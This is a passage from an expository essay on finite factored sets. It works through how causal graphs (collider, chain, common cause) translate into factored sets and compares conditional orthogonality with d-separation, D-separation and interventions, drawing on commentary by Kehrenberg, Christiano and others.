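Three extensions deal with this in different ways. In *Countably Factored Spaces*, the pseudonymous author Diffractor allows countably many factors but restricts the theory to compact metrizable spaces and well-behaved partitions of them. This excludes X, because truncating an infinite subset at later and later points gives finite subsets arbitrarily close to it. Histories and the semigraphoid axioms carry over, but Diffractor could prove only that orthogonality implies independence. Diffractor also reports that Filan independently extended all the results, including both directions of the theorem, to countable sets, which can have only finitely many factors. According to Wache, Garrabrant suspected that the theorem would hold for infinite sets with finitely many factors but not for arbitrary numbers of factors. *A Theory of Structural Independence*,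 from December 2024, proves both directions for any number of independent factors, finite or infinite, by changing what the theorem claims. It fixes a reference distribution, considers only distributions that give probability zero to the same events, and ignores differences that have probability zero. Under such a reference, X counts as constant and has an empty history. The two distributions on subsets of the natural numbers give probability zero to different events, so they need separate references. The paper also shows that no single definition of history would work for every reference. In the finite case, the uniform distribution gives every outcome positive probability and can serve as a reference for all the others, so Garrabrant's original theorem doesn't need to mention one.

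## Causal graphs rewritten as factored sets

We can translate any causal graph whose variables have finitely many values into a finite factored set, which lets us compare the theory with Pearl's on the same examples. In Pearl's theory, each node is a function of its parents and its own noise, which is independent of the noise at all the other nodes. In the translation, each node's noise becomes a factor, and the node itself becomes a partition that the factors determine. A node without parents consists only of noise, so it can serve as a factor directly.

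### Two coins and a die

In *Exploring Finite Factored Sets with some toy examples*, Thomas Kehrenberg tried rewriting three small causal graphs as factored sets. The first is a collider, A → C ← B, where A and B are bits and a six-sided die N adds noise to C. If the die shows 6, C is 0. Otherwise, C is A XOR B, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

The factors are A, B and N, so S has 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 outcomes. These are the values of C:

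| A, B | Die shows 1 to 5 | Die shows 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

A and B are factors, so their histories are {A} and {B}. Because these are disjoint, A and B are orthogonal. The history of C is {A, B, N}. It includes the die, N, because when the bits differ, changing the die from 5 to 6 changes C from 1 to 0. A and B are therefore both strictly before C, which matches the arrows.

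Now we condition on C. It is 1 in 10 outcomes and 0 in the other 14, and a split of the factors is allowed only if its two counts multiply to that number:

| Split | Given C = 1 (10 outcomes) | Given C = 0 (14 outcomes) |
|---|---|---|
| A / B, N | 2 × 10 = 20 | 2 × 12 = 24 |
| B / A, N | 2 × 10 = 20 | 2 × 12 = 24 |
| N / A, B | 5 × 2 = 10 | 6 × 4 = 24 |

Given C = 1, the blocks are {A, B} and {N}, so h(A|C=1) and h(B|C=1) are both {A, B}. Given C = 0, no split is allowed, so both histories are {A, B, N}. Because the histories overlap, A and B are not orthogonal given C, as expected when C is a collider.

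Kehrenberg reaches the same conclusion but puts the die in the history of A in both cases. He shows correctly that {A} is not enough given C = 1, since taking A from one outcome and B from another can make the bits match. He then adds both B and the die, although B is enough. The mistake seems to come from how he paraphrases the second condition in the definition. His version requires either the set or its complement to determine on its own whether the outcome is in the event, and neither {A, B} nor {N} does that here. The actual condition only requires the event to be a product, with one constraint on the set and another on its complement. C = 1 is such an event because it holds exactly when the bits differ and the die doesn't show 6.

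The correction matters when inferring the die's value. Given C = 1, a fair die is equally likely to show any number from 1 to 5, whatever A is. Given C = 0, A can affect the probability of a six. Suppose B is 1 with probability 0.9. If A is 0, the bits probably differ, so C is most likely 0 because of a six, which has probability 2/3. If A is 1, the bits probably match, and the probability of a six is only 2/11.

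If we add N to the graph as a third parent of C, A and N are not d-separated given C. They are also not orthogonal given the variable C, since that would require their histories to be disjoint for both values of C. But their histories are disjoint when C is 1, so A and N are independent in that case. Researchers on causal graphs call this context-specific independence, and the arrows alone don't show it.

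### A factor for each row of a table

Kehrenberg had to choose a rule for C because a graph doesn't specify one. Garrabrant and colleagues give a construction that allows every rule. The usual description of a node's probabilities is a table with a row for each combination of its parents' values. Their construction turns each row into a factor, whose value is the value the node will take if its parents have that combination.

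In the chain A → B → C, suppose each variable is a bit. A has no parents, so it has one factor, a. B has one factor for each value of A, b₀ and b₁, and C has one for each value of B, c₀ and c₁. There are 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 factors with two values each, so the set has 2⁵ = 32 elements.

We find the nodes' values in an element by starting at the root and following the arrows. Suppose a = 1, b₀ = 0, b₁ = 1, c₀ = 1 and c₁ = 0. Then A is 1, so B takes the value of b₁, which is 1, and C takes the value of c₁, which is 0. The values of b₀ and c₀ are unused. Each of the eight combinations of A, B and C therefore comes from four elements, which differ only in the two unused factors.

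In general, the factored set has a factor (v, p) for every node v and every combination p of values for v's parents. Each factor has one part for each value of v. To find the value of v in a given element, we first find the combination p of its parents' values, then read the value of v from the factor (v, p). We can always find the parents' values first because the graph has no cycles.

The unused factors specify what would have happened otherwise. In an example Garrabrant gives in the comments on his 2021 talk, someone flips a biased coin, then rolls a six-sided die after heads or a ten-sided die after tails. There are 6 + 10 = 16 possible observations, but the factored set has 2 × 6 × 10 = 120 elements, because each element also includes the result that the unrolled die would have given. Each observation with heads corresponds to ten elements, and each one with tails to six.

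The size of the factored set depends on the arrows:

| Graph on three bits | Factors | Elements |
|---|---|---|
| no arrows | 3 | 8 |
| chain or common cause | 5 | 32 |
| collider | 6 | 64 |
| an arrow between every pair | 7 | 128 |

When the variables are bits, each factor is described by one probability, so the number of factors equals the number of probabilities to specify. A graph on three bits with an arrow between every pair has seven factors, the same as the number of probabilities needed to specify an arbitrary distribution on eight outcomes, and it rules out no distribution.

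The distributions on the factored set give the nodes every distribution that fits the graph, and no others. The results below rely only on this fact. Garrabrant and colleagues make the stronger claim that the two sets of distributions correspond one to one, which is not quite true. If A is always 0, b₁ never affects B, so distributions on the factored set that differ only in the bias of b₁ give the nodes the same probabilities.

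### The chain, one step at a time

Without conditioning, the histories in the chain grow along the arrows:

- h(A) = {a}
- h(B) = {a, b₀, b₁}
- h(C) = {a, b₀, b₁, c₀, c₁}

In every graph, a node's history consists of its own factors and those of its ancestors, so a node X is an ancestor of a node Y exactly when X is strictly before Y.

A and C share the factor a, so they are not orthogonal. To check whether they are orthogonal given B, we start with B = 1.

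1. B is 1 if b₀ = 1 when a = 0, or b₁ = 1 when a = 1. Four of the eight combinations of a, b₀ and b₁ satisfy this. In the order a, b₀, b₁, they are 010, 011, 101 and 111.
2. The event places no restriction on c₀ and c₁, so each is a block on its own, and the event has 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 elements.
3. The other three factors can't be separated. If we split off any one of them, it takes two values and the other two take three combinations, which would give six combinations instead of four. So {a, b₀, b₁} is a block.
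4. The combinations 011 and 111 differ in A, so h(A|B=1) = {a, b₀, b₁}.
5. C now equals c₁, so h(C|B=1) = {c₁}.

Given B = 0, the same three factors form a block and C equals c₀. The histories of A and C are disjoint in both cases, so A and C are orthogonal given B.

Kehrenberg gets the same answer with one noise factor for each node. We can obtain his version from the 32 elements by merging b₀ and b₁ into one four-valued factor, and likewise c₀ and c₁. Merging doesn't change the probabilities of A, B and C, because no element uses both b₀ and b₁. By the fundamental theorem, it also doesn't change which functions of the nodes are orthogonal.

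The eight three-bit strings discussed earlier are a chain with a more restrictive rule, which ties the last bit's probabilities after a 0 to its probabilities after a 1. In the 32-element set, these probabilities can vary independently because c₀ and c₁ have separate biases.

### A common cause

Suppose Z is a common cause of X and Y, as in the graph X ← Z → Y. The factors are z, x₀, x₁, y₀ and y₁. The histories of X and Y are {z, x₀, x₁} and {z, y₀, y₁}. They share z, so X and Y are not orthogonal, and neither history contains the other, so neither variable is before the other. Given Z = 1, z is constant, X equals x₁ and Y equals y₁, so the histories are {x₁} and {y₁}. Given Z = 0, they are {x₀} and {y₀}. The histories are disjoint in both cases, so X and Y are orthogonal given Z, just as two measurements of Alice were orthogonal given her height.

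The chain X → Z → Y puts X strictly before Z, and the common-cause graph puts Z strictly before X. With these translations, factored sets can't tell the two apart from data, and neither can d-separation, because the two graphs allow exactly the same distributions of X, Y and Z. By the fundamental theorem, any functions of the three nodes are orthogonal in one translation exactly when they are orthogonal in the other. The translations differ only in their hidden factors, which nobody observes.

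### d-separation as a special case

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two sets of nodes are d-separated given a third exactly when the corresponding variables are orthogonal given it. By the fundamental theorem, they are orthogonal exactly when they are independent given the third under every distribution on the factored set, and therefore under every distribution that fits the graph. Together, these results give the classical theorem, which Geiger and colleagues state for disjoint sets of nodes.

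As printed, however, the argument can't be used to derive the classical theorem, because the proof that d-separation matches orthogonality relies on that theorem. The paper says a direct proof is possible but doesn't give one. According to *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*, Mayer's thesis also proves the equivalence.

One half of a direct proof is short and uses another test for d-separation, which Geiger and colleagues credit to Lauritzen and others. The test uses an undirected graph containing only the nodes in X, Y and Z and their ancestors. Edges join each node to its parents and any two parents of the same child to each other. Z d-separates X from Y exactly when every path between X and Y in this graph passes through Z.

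Suppose that deleting Z splits the remaining nodes into separate pieces, none of which contains nodes from both X and Y. A node and its parents are all joined to one another, so those outside Z lie in a single piece, and we can assign all of the node's factors to it. If a node and its parents are all in Z, the node's factors form a piece of their own. Once we fix the values of Z, the nodes in each piece depend only on that piece's factors. Whether a node in Z takes its fixed value also depends only on the factors of a single piece. The event that Z takes these values is therefore a product with one requirement for each piece, and the histories of X and Y given Z share no factor.

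In the chain, deleting B leaves A and C in separate pieces. B's factors go with A, its parent, which gives the split between {a, b₀, b₁} and {c₀, c₁} found above. In the collider, A and B share the child C, so we join them, and they stay in one piece after we delete C. The other half of the proof must show that whenever a path between X and Y is unblocked, they share a factor for some values of Z.

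### Functions of nodes

A factored set gives a history to every function of the nodes, such as their sum, their maximum or whether they match. In Kehrenberg's collider, let D record whether the two bits differ. D is not a node in his graph, but it has the history {A, B}, so it is strictly before C. Given that the bits differ, A has the history {A, B} and C has the history {N}. Given that they match, C is always 0 and has an empty history. So A and C are orthogonal given D, meaning the bits affect C only through whether they differ.

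The graph can represent this if we add D between the bits and C, but someone has to think of D first. D's parents also determine it completely, and d-separation can miss independences when a graph contains such a node, as the mean-plus-noise example showed.

Translating graphs also does not produce the theory's most distinctive inferences. In Wache's table of two bits, for example, the first bit X is independent of whether the bits match. Translating the graph X → Y gives the factors x, y₀ and y₁. Whether the bits match depends on all three, so it is not orthogonal to X. X and the match are independent only if y₀ is 0 exactly as often as y₁ is 1. Both probabilities are 10% in the table, but in this model that is a coincidence. Wache's inference needs the smaller factored set with four elements, whose factors are X and the match. No graph with only X and Y as nodes translates into it.

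### D-separation with a capital D

Researchers on causal graphs had extended d-separation to handle deterministic nodes by 1990. They called the extension D-separation, with a capital D. *Causal Networks* (2013) describes an early form, ID-separation, which adds the rule that a path is also blocked if the variables we condition on determine some node along it.

*Exploiting Functional Dependencies in Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) illustrates the difference between d-separation and D-separation with a graph in which z points to w, and w points to both x and y. Let z be the month, w the season, x a heating bill and y the sales of ice cream. Under ordinary d-separation, conditioning on the month doesn't block the path between the bill and the sales, because the path runs through the season and we aren't conditioning on that. D-separation counts the path as blocked because the month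 determines the season.

*Bayes-Ball* (Shachter, 2013) gives a procedure for finding the determined nodes. It starts with the nodes we condition on, adds any deterministic node whose parents are all in the collection, and repeats until there is nothing left to add. The paper then restates the theorem that D-separation finds exactly the independences that hold under every distribution that fits the graph and makes each deterministic node a function of its parents. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024) uses this theorem in a proof about removing deterministic nodes from a graph.

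Under Shachter's definition, D-separation covers Garrabrant and colleagues' example of the list, its mean and the noisy reading, although they write that even D-separation doesn't. In the example, the mean and the reading are independent given the list. The list determines the mean, and Shachter's definition lets a determined node block a path even when it is at the end of that path, so the mean blocks the path between itself and the reading.

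The procedure misses some independences because it works only from parents to children. In the earlier example, D records whether the bits A and B differ. Suppose a witness also gives a report R of B, which is sometimes mistaken. The graph then has arrows from A and B to D and from B to R. If we know A and D, we can work out B, so learning R adds no information about B, and the two are independent given A and D. But B is a parent of D, so the procedure never adds B to the determined nodes, and the path B → R stays open.

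This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns every possible function at D. If D instead recorded whether both bits were 1, A being 0 would determine D but leave B unknown, so the report would still be useful. D-separation uses only the fact that D is some function of A and B. In a factored set, D is a particular partition, so the function is part of the model. With the original function, B has an empty history given A and D, so it is orthogonal to R.

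Neither method counts independences that depend on exact probabilities, such as the one between a fair coin and whether it matches another fair coin.

### A graph with hidden roots?

In the comments on Garrabrant's talk, Christiano described the framework in terms closer to Pearl's. A causal graph with N nodes is a model with 2N variables, one for each node and one for its noise. A factored set keeps the independent noise variables and lets the observations be any deterministic functions of them, but drops the assumption of an underlying graph.

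Christiano therefore thought that starting from a set and its factors, instead of from variables, was "basically a red herring". He saw the structural changes as replacing the directed acyclic graph with a bipartite graph, where arrows run only from hidden factors to variables, and allowing deterministic arrows. He would have understood the talk faster if it had started with these changes. Koen Holtman, another commenter, saw some value in the emphasis on factors. Writers on causal graphs usually say little about how to split the world into variables, and different splits can produce very different graphs.

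Garrabrant replied that the bipartite graph seems natural only to someone who starts from Pearl. For readers who work on learning causal structure, he might begin with graphs and later discard them. He finds graphs no longer useful once one works with factored sets, partly because he is interested in uses other than inferring time from data. He also admitted that his surprise at not finding the number of factorizations in the encyclopedia of sequences had influenced how he named and presented the theory. Christiano agreed that the bipartite graph is natural only to someone starting from Pearl, and added that perhaps nothing in the framework corresponds to the graph in a causal model.

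A factored set with two coins as its factors can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each coin to every variable whose history contains it. Both coins then have arrows to V, which records whether they match, and to the discrete partition, which records both results. Although these two variables have the same incoming arrows, the coins are orthogonal given the discrete partition but not given V. The arrows therefore determine ordinary orthogonality but not conditional orthogonality, which also depends on the functions that compute the variables from the coins.

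Christiano's description is accurate because it includes the functions. It also shows that the ingredients of a factored set are not new, since Pearl's theory already included independent noise and deterministic functions. The new parts are the conditional history, which applies to every function of the noise, and the theorem that it identifies all the independences the noise guarantees. Whether to call such a model a graph is then mostly a question of presentation.

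### Can factored sets replace graphs?

Garrabrant and colleagues call factored sets more expressive than graphs. If a graph's d-separations exactly match the independences in a distribution, the factored set translated from that graph matches them too. The converse fails, as they show with an example involving a number from 0 to 2 and whether that number is positive.

Graphs also represent interventions, in which someone sets a variable from outside. According to *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*, Mayer's thesis defines interventions on translated graphs and proves that they give the same probabilities as Pearl's. In the chain, we can set B to 1 by setting both b₀ and b₁ to 1. Suppose A is 1 with probability 0.5, and B is 1 with probability 0.2 when A is 0 and 0.9 when A is 1. If we observe that B is 1, the probability that A is 1 rises to 0.45/0.55 = 9/11. If we set B to 1, the probability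 stays at 0.5, because we haven't changed a.

This requires knowing which factors belong to B. The history of B also contains a, and setting a and b₁ to 1 would also make B equal to 1, but it would intervene on A too. Given the list of nodes, we can find B's own factors by removing from B's history the histories of all nodes strictly before B, which leaves b₀ and b₁.

We can recover the arrows in a similar way. In a translated graph, an ancestor U of a node W is a parent of W exactly when U and W are not orthogonal given W's other ancestors. For example, A is an ancestor of C in the chain, but they are orthogonal given B, so there is no arrow from A to C. Since parents depend on the list of nodes, the set and its factors alone don't determine the arrows. Garrabrant doesn't regard this as a loss, but someone deciding which variable to change next may want to know which causes are direct.

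A graph can also be much smaller than its factored set. A node with ten binary parents needs ten arrows, but its translation gives it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 factors. The ten parents bring the total to 1,034 factors, so the set has 2¹⁰³⁴ elements. Nobody could list these or check every way of splitting the factors. On the graph, the algorithm of Geiger and colleagues finds everything that is d-separated from a given set of nodes in time proportional to the number of arrows. The graph is therefore still the practical choice for questions about the nodes themselves.

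Inferring a model from data is harder still. When a reader asked how to identify the factored set that models a distribution, Wache replied that infinitely many do. For example, one can always add a coin that affects nothing observed. She thought there was probably a formal procedure for finding causal relationships with factored sets, but wasn't sure whether anyone had written it up. Mayer proved that inference is decidable, but that doesn't mean it is fast. Garrabrant listed an efficient program for small examples among the open problems, and expected the task to be "very intractable" without new mathematical ideas.

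Finally, graphs are easier to read. In a later review of Garrabrant's talk, the commenter habryka wrote that after a year or two of thinking about factored sets, he kept going back to Pearl's diagrams. He wasn't sure why, but suspected that his dislike of combinatorics was part of the reason. To Kehrenberg, the rule for conditional histories feels "closer to a fundamental law" than d-separation, which had always seemed a little arbitrary to him. But he had limited success drawing the histories in his chain, and he still considers a graph a very good way to show which variables depend on which.
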